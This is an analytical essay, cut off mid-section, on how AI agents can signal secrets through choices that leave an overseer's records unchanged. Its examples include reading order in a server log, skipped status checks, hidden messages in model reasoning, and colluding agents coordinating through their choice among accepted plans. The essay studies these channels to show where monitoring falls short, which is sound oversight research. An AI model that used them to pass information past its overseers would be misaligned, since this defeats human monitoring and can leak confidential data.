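# Actions that carry information without changing the state an overseer measures

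## Background: agents, states and the measurement of information

An artificial agent is a system that repeatedly observes a situation and chooses an action. Examples include a language model that can search a company's files, run programs and send messages, and a program that steers a robot. People who use such agents usually want to check them, and many checks examine results, such as which files changed, what a database contains afterwards, or whether the requested document exists. These checks can miss some leaks of information. Several courses of action often lead to the same result, and someone who can see which one the agent took may learn something from the choice, even though the choice does not affect anything the check measures.

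The overseer is the person or program that penalises, grades, approves or blocks the agent's actions. The receiver is whoever could learn something from the agent's behaviour, whether or not the agent intends it.

### The confinement problem

Lampson (1973) described this worry half a century before today's agents. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, he considered a customer who runs someone else's program on private data. The customer can control which data the program reads or modifies, but the program has to read its input to do its job, and it may then pass that input on to its owner. Lampson called the task of preventing this the confinement problem. He noted that it is harder than catching bad work, because a program that does its job badly produces wrong outputs that the customer can show as evidence, while a leak generally leaves no sign.

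Some of Lampson's examples are crude, such as a program that writes the data into a file its owner can open. Others use features not meant for communication. The owner must receive a copy of the customer's bill, so the amount can encode something about the customer's data. A program can vary how heavily it loads the machine, and another program running at the same time can detect the slowdown. One example needs only permission to read files. If the system stops anyone from writing to a file while another program has it open, a second program can find out whether the file is in use. The first program can therefore send a message by opening and closing files, without changing their contents.

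Lampson used the term "covert channels" only for means "not intended for information transfer at all", such as the load on the machine, and classified the example of the open files as storage. In broader later usage, a covert channel is a way of deliberately sending information through something not meant for communication, which includes both cases. A side channel is an observable by-product of normal operation, such as timing, that leaks information without any sender intending it. Lampson thought that isolating a program from all others would solve the problem but was "quite impractical", and he doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity.

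### States, actions and transitions

Describing actions that lead to the same result precisely requires a model of how an agent acts. The usual model is the Markov decision process (MDP). *Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, 2026) defines an MDP by a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities, a reward function and a discount factor. At each step the world is in some state s, the agent takes an action a, and the world moves to the next state s′. The transition probability T(s′ | s, a) is the chance that action a in state s leads to s′. Suppose s is "the email is a draft" and a is "press send". If the connection fails one time in fifty, then T(sent | draft, send) is 0.98 and T(draft | draft, send) is 0.02.

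The reward is a number that scores each step, and the discount factor, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A policy, π(a | s), gives the probability that the agent takes action a when the world is in state s. In the standard theory, the agent seeks a policy that maximises the expected total of discounted rewards. Ding separates policies that depend only on the current state from more general ones that may use the whole history. Policies that use history matter for leaks because something the agent read an hour ago can influence a choice it makes now.

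"Markov" means that the chance of the next state depends only on the present state and action. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) points out that this assumption loses no generality, since one can always enlarge the state to include the entire past. Whether an action "changes the state" therefore depends on what one chooses to include in the state. Two different actions never lead to the same state if it includes a record of every past action, but a great many do if it includes only the contents of some files.

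### A language model with tools

A chatbot that answers a single question is a trivial case of this framework. The prompt is the only state, the answer is the only action, and then the episode ends. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this case with a language model that acts over many steps. The model is the policy. It assigns probabilities to possible continuations of the text so far, and some of those continuations are commands to tools.

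Zhang and colleagues divide the actions of such an agent into text, meant for a person or a program to interpret, and structured actions, which call a tool or operate on an environment. Structured actions either fetch new information or modify the external state. The standard description therefore already includes a large class of actions that by definition leave that state unchanged, namely all of the text and much of the tool use. The whole purpose of text is to convey information. This is ordinary when the text answers a user, but it causes difficulty when someone assumes that an action affects no one because it leaves the state unchanged.

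*ProgAgent* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026), a system for training agents to call tools from program code, splits the state into an environment part, which holds databases, workspace files and executable tools, and an interaction part, which holds the instructions, the results returned so far and the agent's reasoning. A tool call may change the environment part, while every action and result lengthens the interaction part. Two runs can therefore end with identical databases but different histories.

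### What an overseer records

The agent seldom sees the full state. In Murphy's example of a maze, it may see only what is in front of it, and the same image of a door could fit many locations. Researchers call this a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the agent receives only an observation that depends on the world's state. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (Li, Inan et al., 2026) describes a company workspace whose state may include millions of files and documents, service configurations and system logs. That is far too much to give a language model as input, and access rules would forbid some of it anyway.

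An overseer works from a record whose contents someone chose. The monitored state is the part of the environment that the overseer records and compares. In *ProgAgent*, a short program checks the agent's final response and the final state of the environment, and awards 1 if everything is right and 0 otherwise. This check is not described as covering the order in which the agent consulted its sources. In *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a test for agents that manage customer records, the evaluation covers the complete sequence of steps as well as the final records. The two designs would treat the same run differently if only its sequence of steps were unusual.

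Oversight is state-based when its verdict depends only on the monitored state before and after the agent acts. Penalties on side effects often have this form. The rule that read-only actions need no approval is based on a similar idea, that reading is safe because it changes nothing.

Li, Inan and colleagues propose a simulator that predicts what an action would do by inspecting the real system through read-only tools. They justify this on the ground that inspection "does not modify its state", but they also count system logs as part of the state. The two statements can't both be strictly true on a server that logs each read, because every inspection adds a line to the log. The inconsistency is probably harmless for their purpose. They want many simulated runs to consult one live system without disturbing each other, and a line in an access log will rarely alter what another run finds in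 a customer's file. But that line can carry information to a receiver who reads the log.

A receiver may not see the same things that an overseer records. In *Actions Speak Louder Than Words*, Wu, Chen and Gündüz (2025) study an agent that embeds a message in its actions while also pursuing a reward. In earlier work the receiver sees both actions and states, but theirs sees only the sequence of states. They consider this more realistic because other parties usually cannot observe an agent's actions. Such a receiver learns nothing from the agent's choice between two actions that always lead to the same states. The assumption may well fit robots in a shared room, but it often doesn't fit software agents, because the servers, networks and services they act through keep records of requests, and people other than the overseer can read those records.

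### Bits, entropy and mutual information

What an observer learns from a choice can be measured in bits. Claude Shannon introduced this measure in a 1948 paper that, according to SFI Press' *From the Analog to the Digital*, brought the word "bit" into scientific and popular use. The measure depends only on probabilities, not on what a message is about. *A visual introduction to information theory* (Pinkard and Waller, 2022) equates gaining information with reducing uncertainty, and explains that an observer gains exactly one bit each time they rule out half of the probability. An outcome that had probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits. A fair coin lands heads with probability 1/2, so seeing the result gives log₂ 2 = 1 bit.

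Entropy is the average of this quantity over all the outcomes that might occur:

H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂(1/p(x))

When every outcome is equally likely, the formula reduces to the logarithm of the number of outcomes. A choice among eight equally likely options has an entropy of log₂ 8 = 3 bits, which matches the three yes-or-no questions needed to find the right option by repeated halving. Unequal probabilities lower the entropy. In Pinkard and Waller's example, marbles in four colours with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 have an entropy of 1.75 bits, compared with 2 bits for four equally likely colours. Similarly, an observer can guess much of what an agent with strong habits will do, so the agent's actual choice is less informative.

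Entropy concerns one uncertain thing. Mutual information concerns two, and measures how much the observation of one reduces uncertainty about the other on average:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

Here H(X | Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains once one knows Y. Suppose a colleague is in one of eight equally likely meeting rooms, four on each of two floors. The uncertainty is 3 bits at first. Seeing which floor the lift stopped at narrows this to four rooms, or 2 bits, so it provides 1 bit of information about the room. If the lift's display is wrong one time in ten, it provides only about 0.53 bits. If the display shows floors at random, it provides none. Mutual information is zero exactly when the two variables are independent.

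Mutual information can never exceed the entropy of either quantity. An agent that always does the same thing has no entropy in its behaviour, and so its behaviour cannot reveal a secret. The reverse does not hold. An agent that picks among eight equivalent actions by rolling an eight-sided die has 3 bits of entropy in its behaviour and reveals nothing about any secret, because the die knows no secrets. Varied behaviour makes a leak possible, and it takes a connection between the behaviour and the secret to make one actual. (The capacity of a channel, the highest rate at which it can carry information reliably, builds on the same quantity.)

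To calculate mutual information, an investigator must know the joint probabilities, meaning how often each behaviour occurs with each value of the secret. A single run of an agent gives only one pair of behaviour and secret value, which is not enough to estimate these frequencies. The result also does not depend on intention, so a deliberate signal and an equally reliable accidental tell have the same mutual information with the secret.

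### Ten files and one summary

For example, a language model assistant with access to a file server might be told to read ten files, in any order, and write one summary of them. Reading the files does not change their contents, and the summary is assumed to be word for word the same whatever the order. A real language model may well phrase the summary differently if it reads the files in a different order, but this simplification isolates the order of reading from everything else.

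The overseer compares the ten files before and after the task and checks the summary. The files and the summary are the monitored state. The file server keeps a log of which file the assistant opened and when. The receiver is an outside contractor who maintains the server and can read this log. Suppose also that the assistant knows something from an earlier conversation that the contractor should not learn, such as whether the company has accepted a takeover offer.

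Every order of reading the files takes ten reads and one write, so every order earns the assistant the same reward. Discounting doesn't change this, because it only favours finishing in fewer steps. In Murphy's arithmetic, with a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. Something other than the reward must therefore determine the order, and it may be innocent. The assistant might read the files alphabetically or follow a habit left by its training. It might also open the contracts first because it is thinking about a takeover, without intending to tell the contractor anything, and the log would then be a side channel. Or it might choose the order so that the contractor can read the answer from it, which would make the log a covert channel. In each case the overseer finds ten unchanged files and a correct summary.

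## What it means for an action to signal without changing the state

In the ten-file example, the order of reading changed the server's log but not the files, so a definition has to start from the record the overseer keeps.

### Redundant actions

Let s be the state of the world before the agent acts and S′ the state afterwards. (The capital letter marks a quantity in which chance may play a part.) Let f(s) be the monitored state, the part of s that the overseer records. Two actions a and b are redundant at s if they give every possible value v of the record the same probability:

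P(f(S′) = v | s, a) = P(f(S′) = v | s, b)

Here, "without changing the state" means that choosing one action over another makes no difference to what the overseer records. The record can still change: saving a report changes a folder, but two ways of saving that produce the same file are redundant. Redundant actions must give each recorded outcome the same probability, but their results on a given occasion may differ. If two connections to a database each fail one time in fifty, choosing between them is redundant, even if only one fails today. If one of them fails one time in ten, the choice does affect the record, though an overseer would need many runs to notice.

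Baram, Tennenholtz and Mannor (2021) use a stricter version of this idea in *Action Redundancy in Reinforcement Learning*, where they call actions redundant when they lead to the same next state. They study exploration. Some training methods reward an agent for varying its actions so that it will visit more varied states, but switching between redundant actions doesn't vary the states. In their smallest example, two of three actions lead to the same state. An agent that picks all three equally often has log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, of entropy in its actions. It reaches one state two thirds of the time and the other one third, so the next state has only 0.92 bits of entropy. Baram and colleagues treat the 0.67-bit difference as waste and design algorithms to remove it, but it could also carry a message to someone who can see the actions.

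Their comparison uses the complete state, but an overseer records only part of it. Actions that lead to the same complete state are redundant for every possible record. Many more actions are redundant only for a particular record. For example, if the overseer checks only one folder, creating a temporary file outside it is redundant with not creating the file.

An action that is redundant at one step may also affect the record later. Suppose an agent leaves a note in an unmonitored folder, reads it an hour later and edits a monitored file accordingly. Writing the note didn't change the record at the time, but it led to a change by the end of the task. If an overseer compares only the start and finish of a task, a and b should therefore stand for whole sequences of actions.

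### From redundancy to a signal

Let M be the message, meaning whatever the agent's behaviour might reveal. In the ten-file example it is the answer to whether the company has accepted the takeover offer. The agent need not want to send it. Let Y be the receiver's view, everything the receiver observes. A signal without a change of state needs redundant actions, a view Y that tells those actions apart, and an agent whose choice among them depends on M. Then, for a fixed starting state,

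I(M; f(S′)) = 0 while I(M; Y) > 0

The zero follows from the probability that the record takes the value v given a message m, which is the sum of π(a | s, m) × P(v | s, a) over all the actions the agent might take. If M influences only a choice among redundant actions, P(v | s, a) is the same for all of them and can be factored out of the sum. The agent's remaining choice probabilities add up to 1 whatever the message, so the record is independent of M. The starting state has to be fixed because the files may already contain the news about the takeover. The record would then reveal M both before and after the agent acts, even though the agent's behaviour added nothing to it.

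Suppose there is a 50% chance that the offer was accepted. The assistant opens the contracts first 90% of the time if it was, and 50% of the time if it wasn't. The contractor can't tell which is true from the files or the summary, but can get about 0.15 bits per task from the log. This is a weak hint that gets stronger over repeated tasks, and a habit of the assistant's would be enough to produce it.

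The contractor sees less than the overseer in most respects and may not be able to open any files. But a receiver only needs to distinguish actions that the record treats as the same.

Each condition matters. For example, suppose there are no redundant actions and the assistant can reveal the answer only by wording the summary differently. The receiver may still learn the answer, but the record then depends on M too. The overseer therefore has the evidence, though it may not understand what the wording means.

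However, comparing actions in pairs is not quite enough to rule out redundancy. Suppose an agent has one command that deletes a file, one that leaves it alone, and a faulty one that deletes it half the time. No two of these are redundant. But using the faulty command gives the record the same probabilities as tossing a coin to choose between the other two, and the agent could choose between these two procedures according to M. The definition should therefore cover randomised choices as well as single actions.

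A receiver who sees only the overseer's record, or something computed from it, gets no signal, because processing data cannot add information about M that the data lacked. Wu and colleagues make this precise with a model in which the receiver sees states but not actions. They treat the environment as a channel with the action X as its input and the next state S⁺ as its output, and prove that its capacity is the largest value of I(X; S⁺ | S) that any policy achieves, where S is the current state. If all actions led to the same states with the same probabilities, that capacity would be zero. Every message in their model therefore affects which states follow, and an overseer who recorded the full sequence of states would have the same evidence as the receiver.

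The last condition fails when the agent's choice doesn't depend on M, as when the assistant reads the files in alphabetical or random order. The log is still readable and the actions are still redundant, but the order of the reads carries no information about M.

### The objection that something always changes

A signal has to reach its receiver through some physical change, such as a line in a log, a voltage on a wire or a delay. Signalling without changing the state therefore seems impossible.

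The objection is correct about the complete state of the world and consistent with the definition. The log line is part of S′ but not of f(S′), and "unchanged" refers only to f(S′). Similarly, in Lampson's example of the open file, the file's contents stay the same while the operating system's record of whether the file is in use changes. The definition doesn't require messages to exist without physical carriers.

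It suggests recording every action as a remedy. If f(s) contains every past action, no two different actions are redundant, so by definition the phenomenon cannot occur.

Recording everything is hard in practice. A log that rounds times to the nearest second records pauses of 0.6 and 1.4 seconds as equal, but a receiver with a more precise clock can tell them apart. Recording also creates new things to observe. The file server's log would help the overseer, but the contractor also reads it, so each additional record needs its own access restrictions.

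Even if the overseer records the order in which the assistant read the files, it must still decide which orders to accept. If it accepts only one, the assistant cannot signal through the order, but a lot of harmless variation is also forbidden. If it accepts several, the assistant can signal by choosing among them, because they look different in the record but all receive the same verdict.

Tailor (2026), in *Verifier-Bound Communication for LLM Agents*, proves a version of this for language models that exchange messages through an automatic checker. A checker that forces every message into one fixed format removes signals that depend on formatting. But if the rules permit at least two plans that differ in meaning, and nothing determines which one the agent must pick, two colluding agents can communicate through the choice of plan. The theorem assumes that the colluders can read each other's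 choices with almost no error. This is a sensible worst case for designing a checker, but it doesn't establish how well any actual model could communicate this way.

Fuller records are still worth having. They let an investigator go back and look, once someone has an idea of what to look for.

### Two kinds of blindness

An overseer can miss a signal because the record omits it, or because the signal is on record but the overseer can't tell it from ordinary variation. Adding a log or a camera can fix the first problem but doesn't help much with the second, where the overseer needs to know something about the behaviour, such as how it would have looked if the secret had been different.

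Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, study the case where the overseer has the entire message. Classical detection compares a suspect message with a known distribution of innocent ones. They argue that nobody can obtain this distribution for the reasoning a language model writes out before it answers, because an investigator collecting innocent examples would first have to know which examples contain something hidden. Normal reasoning also varies a lot from one model to another. Looking for odd passages can miss hidden content that reads normally and flag strange wording that is a harmless product of training.

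Mutual information does not separate an overseer in this position from the receiver. It measures what an ideal observer who knew all the probabilities could infer. Encrypting a text can leave that quantity intact while making the text useless to anyone without the key. Anwar and colleagues therefore measure usable information, defined as how much a message improves the best performance that a given class of readers can achieve on some task. They compare the receiver with what they call a sentinel, a trusted agent of similar ability who does not know the code. The steganographic gap is the difference between the two improvements:

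gap = receiver's gain from the message − sentinel's gain from the message

Suppose a message raises the receiver's success rate on a task from 50% to 90%, and the sentinel's from 50% to 55%. The receiver gains 40 percentage points and the sentinel gains 5, a gap of 35, so most of the message's useful information is available only to someone who knows the code.

This avoids the need for the missing distribution, but the auditor has to choose a task for which the hidden content is useful and see how the receiver performs on it. That is feasible when the receiver is a language model in a laboratory, but much less so when it is the contractor in the takeover example, who might use the news weeks later to buy shares in a transaction that nobody connects with a file server. The result also depends on how capable the sentinel is, as Anwar and colleagues acknowledge. And the method cannot work if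 the auditor never captured the message, because there is then nothing to give the sentinel.

### How the idea differs from its neighbours

A side effect is a change that an agent causes but its task did not call for, such as a deleted backup. An agent that deletes the backup every time causes a side effect without revealing a secret. An agent can instead reveal a secret through the order of its reads, with no side effect on the monitored state. The receiver may then act on the secret, possibly with large consequences, but those result from the receiver's own decision.

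Covert channels and side channels only partly overlap with signals of this kind. In Lampson's example of the bill, the amount carries the message and the customer can see it. This is a covert channel, but it changes the monitored state if that state includes the bill. The file server's log can be either kind of channel without changing the monitored state. A side channel may also change the monitored state, for example if a program happens to write larger files when it handles certain secrets.

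Steganography requires the message to be inconspicuous. Under the classical standard that Anwar and colleagues describe, a message with hidden content must be statistically indistinguishable from an innocent one. Signalling outside the record has no such requirement. The assistant could read the files in a very unusual order, and an overseer who looked only at their contents would not notice. Conversely, much steganography is hidden in text that the overseer keeps in full. An agent that both signals outside the record and keeps its behaviour statistically normal would be harder to catch than one that does either alone.

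Economists call messages "cheap talk" when they bind nobody and have no direct effect on anyone's payoff. *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, models a well-informed sender who sends such a message to a receiver, who then makes a decision that affects them both. The paper shows that the messages become vaguer as the two parties' interests diverge. Redundant actions resemble cheap talk when the agent's reward depends only on the monitored state, because choosing one over another doesn't change the reward. But the receiver in the model knows that the sender is communicating and only has to decide how much to believe, whereas an overseer faced with redundant actions must first notice that the agent is communicating at all.

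Openly announced watermarks can meet all three conditions. A watermark is a statistical pattern that a developer builds into a model's word choices so that a detector can later recognise the text. Tailor describes the usual test as a search for skewed frequencies among tokens, the word fragments that a model produces. If a grader accepts the favoured words and their alternatives equally, the choice between them is redundant, a detector can pick it up, and it depends on whether this model wrote the text. Nobody would call an announced watermark a leak, though, because the people responsible for the model have authorised it. The definition identifies a mechanism, and deciding whether a particular use is objectionable also requires knowing who agreed to what.

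### A line in a log and an agreed silence

Whether two actions are redundant depends on what the overseer records. Suppose an agent can either read a file or leave it alone, on a server that logs every read. If the overseer records only the contents of files, the two options are redundant, because neither changes the contents. If the overseer also records the log, they are not redundant, because reading adds a line. If the overseer records only a daily count of reads, reading a file still differs from leaving it alone, but reading one file is redundant with reading another.

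Whether there is a signal then depends on who else can read the log. If the overseer reads it in full and outsiders cannot, an outside receiver cannot tell apart actions that look the same in the record. If the contractor reads it and the overseer does not, the second condition holds, and only the agent's behaviour can keep the contractor from learning the secret.

An agent can also signal by doing nothing. Suppose an agent checks a status page every hour and has agreed with the page's owner that a missed check at noon means yes. The agent can then signal yes by waiting at noon. The definition covers this case because it compares the available actions with one another, not the world before and after an action, and waiting is one of those actions. Waiting and checking both leave the agent's own files unchanged, but the page's owner can tell them apart.

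How surprising the silence is depends on what the receiver expected. If the agent otherwise makes 95% of its checks, a missed check carries log₂(1/0.05), or about 4.3 bits, of surprise, and a completed one carries about 0.07. The information about M may be much less, because some checks fail for unrelated reasons. A check can be missed only if it was expected at a particular time; otherwise the agent is just idle. An overseer with a complete log can therefore still miss the signal. Logs record only what happened, so the gap at noon means something only to a person who has the schedule.

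### The angle of a card

Competitive bridge has long dealt with this problem among humans. Four people play in two partnerships, and partners may not see each other's cards. They bid in an auction and then play their cards one at a time. *Law 73* (2024) allows partners to communicate only through their calls in the auction and the cards they play, with a few specific exceptions. An ordinary record of a hand lists those calls and cards but not the angle at which a card lies on the table. Playing the queen of hearts upright or sideways leaves the same record, so the two actions are redundant, even though the player's partner can see the difference.

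The Court of Arbitration for Sport's *CAS 2016/A/4783 Fulvio Fantoni & Claudio Nunes v. European Bridge League* (2018) concerns an allegation that two leading professionals used this freedom. Fantoni and Nunes played for Monaco at the 2014 European championships. Maaijke Mevius, a Dutch amateur, later watched videos of six of their matches and thought they placed their opening leads, the first card of the play, unnaturally. She suggested that a vertical card meant the player held an ace, king or queen in that suit that the others had not yet seen, and that a horizontal card meant the player held no such card. In September 2015 Kit Woolsey, a professional player, published an analysis in which a slightly extended version of the rule fitted 82 of 85 leads. Fantoni and Nunes denied the accusation.

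An expert for the European Bridge League classified the leads from all thirteen of the pair's matches. Without those from suits in which the player held a single card, the League counted 105:

| | Card horizontal | Card vertical |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen ace, king or queen in the suit | 3 | 42 |
| None | 59 | 1 |

If these counts are taken at face value, the angle carried about 0.75 bits of information per lead, out of 0.99 bits of uncertainty about the high cards. The benefit to a partner would have been smaller, because he also learns from the bidding, the card led and his own hand. The players argued that in 40 hands the alleged signal would have added nothing to what the partner already knew.

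In 2016 the League banned both players for five years and banned them from playing as partners for life. In January 2018 a majority of the Court's panel set the decision aside. Under the law then in force, the gravest possible offence was for partners to exchange information through prearranged methods, and the majority concluded that the League had to prove that such a method existed. The majority found too many inconsistencies in the alleged code. At least 15 cards lay at arguably diagonal angles, and eight of 112 leads contradicted the code. The pair's permitted system of leads counted the jack as a high card and the alleged code did not, so the two would sometimes conflict. In several hands the players had acted against the information the code would have given them.

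The statistics were also in dispute. Everyone accepted that nobody should test a hypothesis on the data that suggested it. An expert for the players presented an arbitrary code supplied by the defence and argued that the same leads would seem to confirm it too. Greg Lawler, a mathematician reporting for the League, had calculated that even if investigators had looked at a million codes, the chance that any would fit so well by luck was below one in a hundred million. The League also counted the leads from the seven matches that Mevius had not used. All 27 vertical cards came from suits with an unseen high card, and none of the 32 horizontal ones did. The majority did not find the League's calculations from fresh data reliable either, partly because they also drew on video from an earlier tournament in which the angles were hard to make out. It also objected that the League's experts had left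 ambiguous cards out of some calculations, which could only improve the fit.

Some of this reasoning is weak on whether the angle carried information. Diagonal cards and occasional contradictions would make a channel noisy, but a noisy channel still carries information. The reasoning is stronger on whether two people had agreed on this particular code, which the majority thought was the legal question, because a correlation does not by itself establish an agreement. The majority added that the League had not proved its case, which did not mean the players were innocent. According to Neapolitan Club's *Fantunes FIGB Sentence*, an Italian tribunal had earlier reached the opposite conclusion, citing the orientation of cards on 121 of 127 occasions, but the Italian federation revoked that judgment after the Court's ruling.

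Observers missed the signal in this case for two reasons. A written record of the hands omits the angle of the cards, so no analysis of that record could have raised the question of what the angle meant. The videos showed the angle, but it looked like ordinary untidiness until Mevius asked what it might mean. Even with a specific code and more than a hundred leads to test it on, tribunals disagreed about what the evidence proved.

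The World Bridge Federation has since revised Laws 73 and 89, with effect from 1 January 2024. Its announcement, *Changes to the 2017 Laws of Duplicate Bridge* (2023), gives fair and consistent play as the reason and does not mention the case. A marked-up comparison of the old and new *Law 73* shows that the sentence about prearranged methods was removed. The new Law 89 allows statistical analysis as evidence. It also lists a statistically significant correlation between a player's manner and the player's cards as a possible ground for finding wrongdoing, regardless of what the partner did afterwards. In the terms used above, the rule no longer requires proof of a shared code, and evidence that Y depends on M may be enough.

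The laws also distinguish deliberate signals from accidental ones. A player who tries to communicate by a prohibited means commits an offence. An unintended hesitation is generally not an infraction, but the partner who notices it must carefully avoid taking advantage of it. The same duty applies to an unexpected failure to alert, since that silence also carries information. However, a player with an unconscious habit of laying down good cards differently could produce a significant correlation without intending to signal. Under Law 89, officials "may" treat such a correlation as grounds, so they still have to judge whether it came from a habit or a code.

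## What penalties, graders and permissions based on state can register

Which actions count as redundant depends on what the overseer records. People who build oversight for AI agents have mostly chosen what to record with damage in mind. They penalise side effects, compare databases at the end of a task, or let an agent read without asking permission. The ten-file example is a useful test of each approach.

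### Penalties for side effects

An impact penalty is an amount that designers subtract from an agent's reward for the side effects it causes. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the agent a total reward at each step of

r(s, a) − β × d(s⁺; b)

Here r is the reward for the task, s⁺ is the state after the action, b is a baseline state, d measures how far s⁺ deviates from b, and β sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty is meant to make the agent walk around a vase that stands on its shortest path, which takes only a little longer, without stopping it from breaking eggs when its task is to make an omelette.

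If the baseline b is the starting state, the agent has a reason to prevent changes that people make. In a simulated sushi restaurant, agents with this baseline took a dish off the conveyor belt before a customer could eat it. If b is the state that would have resulted had the agent never acted, the agent may rescue a vase from a conveyor belt, collect its reward and then put the vase back to break, because it would have broken anyway. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare each action with doing nothing for that one step.

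Their measure of deviation, relative reachability, is the average loss of access to other states:

d(s⁺; b) = (1/N) Σ max(R(b; x) − R(s⁺; x), 0)

The sum runs over all N states x in the model. R(s; x) measures how easily the agent could get from s to x. If speed doesn't matter, R(s; x) is the highest probability, under any policy, of ever reaching x. Breaking a hundred vases puts more states out of reach than breaking one, so it gets a larger penalty. A simpler measure, based only on whether the agent can return to the baseline, gives both actions the maximum penalty.

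Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, generalise this idea under the name attainable utility preservation. Designers supply some auxiliary goals in addition to the task, and the penalty is the change in the agent's ability to achieve them:

penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

The symbol ∅ stands for doing nothing. Qᵢ(s, a) is the total discounted reward the agent could expect under auxiliary goal i if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal as well as possible. Turner and colleagues divide the penalty by the sum of the Qᵢ(s, ∅), so that the units of the goals don't matter, and subtract a multiple of the result from the agent's reward. The penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses, because otherwise an agent could avoid shutdown without penalty.

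The auxiliary goals don't have to resemble what the designers want. Turner and colleagues drew them at random in small grid worlds, and as few as five were enough. They reason that a large disruption, such as breaking a factory's equipment, interferes with many goals at once, probably including the correct one.

### Two reading orders, with and without the contractor

Suppose the model behind the penalty contains only the contents of the ten files and the summary. Reading a file then leads to the same state as doing nothing. If the auxiliary goals depend only on states, every R and every Q is also the same for both actions, so both penalties are zero for every read. Writing the summary causes the same change whatever order the files were read in, so the order doesn't affect the total of either penalty.

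A slightly richer model might also track which files the assistant has read. Each read would then make the states in which that file is still unread unreachable. But it would remove the same number of states whichever file came next, so relative reachability would still give all orders the same total. Random auxiliary goals could give them different totals, but the differences would come from the random choice of goals and be unrelated to the contractor.

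Now suppose the model includes the contractor, who buys shares as soon as the log shows that the assistant opened the contracts first, can't undo the purchase, and otherwise does nothing. The assistant does the task every day, so it always has another chance to trigger a purchase. The model has two states, one where the contractor has bought shares and one where the contractor hasn't. Doing nothing leaves both states within reach. Opening the contracts first leaves only the state with the purchase, so the deviation is ½ × (1 + 0) = 0.5. Opening any other file first leaves both within reach, so the deviation is 0.

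Suppose attainable utility preservation uses one auxiliary goal that gives a reward of 1 for every step at which the contractor has not bought, with a discount factor of 0.9. Doing nothing then has a value of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Opening the contracts first has a value of only 1, because the rewards stop after the current step. The penalty is therefore 9 for opening the contracts first and 0 for opening another file. The designers must include the contractor in the model, but they need not choose the goals with the contractor in mind, because the two states will almost always have different values under a random goal.

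Both formulas distinguish the two orders here because of what the contractor does next, not because they measure disclosure. If the example is changed so that the task happens only once, the model has three states: no file opened yet, contracts opened first and shares bought, and another file opened first with no purchase. Either first read puts two of the three states out of reach, so relative reachability assigns the same penalty, 2/3, to the order that reveals the news and the order that keeps it secret. If the contractor learns the news but never acts on it, the penalty registers the disclosure only if the model includes what the contractor knows.

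Doing nothing also carries zero penalty by construction. Turner and colleagues compare acting with not acting at each step partly to ensure this. The rule makes sense for preventing damage, because a robot that stands still rarely breaks anything. But the agent that signals yes by skipping its noon check of a status page is not penalized either, even if the model includes the page's owner and their agreement.

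State-based penalties can also miss delayed effects. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent that puts a vase on a conveyor belt. The vase is intact immediately afterwards, and by the time it breaks, the broken vase is part of the baseline for the agent's next action. The same problem arises when an agent writes a log entry on Monday that a contractor won't read until Friday. The remedy is to simulate the future both after the action and after doing nothing, then compare the two. Turner and colleagues compare them at a single later step, so they can miss effects that appear after it. Krakovna and colleagues propose a formula that covers all later steps.

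All of this relies on a model that predicts what other people will do. *Low-impact agency* (2023), a review, points out that "low impact" would in practice mean low impact according to the agent's own model of the world, which is bound to be imperfect and which the agent has an incentive to distort. One proposal in the review is to have the agent predict billions of features of the world, such as the air pressure in Dhaka or the closing price of the Shanghai stock exchange, and penalise deviations. A list that included share prices might register the contractor's trade, but only if the agent predicted that someone would read the log, understand it and buy enough shares to move the price.

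Another proposal in the same review comes closer to the problem of disclosure. It counts an action as low-impact if a better-informed observer could hardly tell from later events whether the agent had taken it or done nothing. Under this test, the log line does count as an impact. But every read leaves a log line, even when an assistant works through the files alphabetically and reveals nothing. The test doesn't measure whether the trace an action leaves depends on a secret.

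Including other people in the model also raises the question of how much of their behaviour to count against the agent. An older list of requirements on TurnTrout, Alexander Turner's website, describes a dilemma between a "clingy" agent, which tries to stop other people from breaking vases, and a "scapegoating" agent, which gets other people to break vases for it. Turner no longer endorses the list as a way of grading impact measures, but the dilemma applies directly to the contractor. If the penalty covers everything the contractor does, the agent has a reason to interfere with the contractor's legitimate business. If the penalty excludes whatever the contractor decides independently, the agent incurs no penalty for leaking the news.

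### A button for a million homes

Penalising an agent's influence gives a different result from penalising its changes to the state. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) discusses measuring influence as empowerment, the highest possible mutual information between an agent's future actions and the future state of the world. An agent locked in a small room has little empowerment, and would have more if it had the key. A designer could try to keep an agent harmless by penalising high empowerment.

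"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" explains why penalizing an agent's empowerment, the maximum information its actions can share with its future state, would not quite work. An agent that can only choose whether to press a button that cuts power to a million homes has at most log₂ 2 = 1 bit of empowerment, regardless of the harm. Conversely, if someone nearby writes down everything the agent does, the agent has the maximum possible empowerment, even if nobody reads the notes.

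The file server's log is a set of notes of this kind. Once the log is part of the state, an empowerment penalty registers the agent's freedom to choose a reading order, which relative reachability misses in a model without the contractor. But the penalty registers what the agent could communicate, whether or not its actual choice depends on a secret. The agent could also lower its penalty by switching off the log, which an overseer may need. Amodei and colleagues warn of a similar incentive, in which an agent might destroy a vase to get rid of the option of breaking it later.

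### Graders that compare databases

People who test agents often inspect the result instead of predicting consequences. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) do this in *τ-bench*, a benchmark for customer service agents. A language model plays the customer, and the agent uses tools to look up and change records while following written company rules. At the end, a program checks that the database is identical to an annotated goal state. The agent's replies must also contain any information the task requires. The agent can look up any records in any order without affecting the comparison, because reading doesn't change the database. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that passing this check may be necessary but not sufficient for good service.

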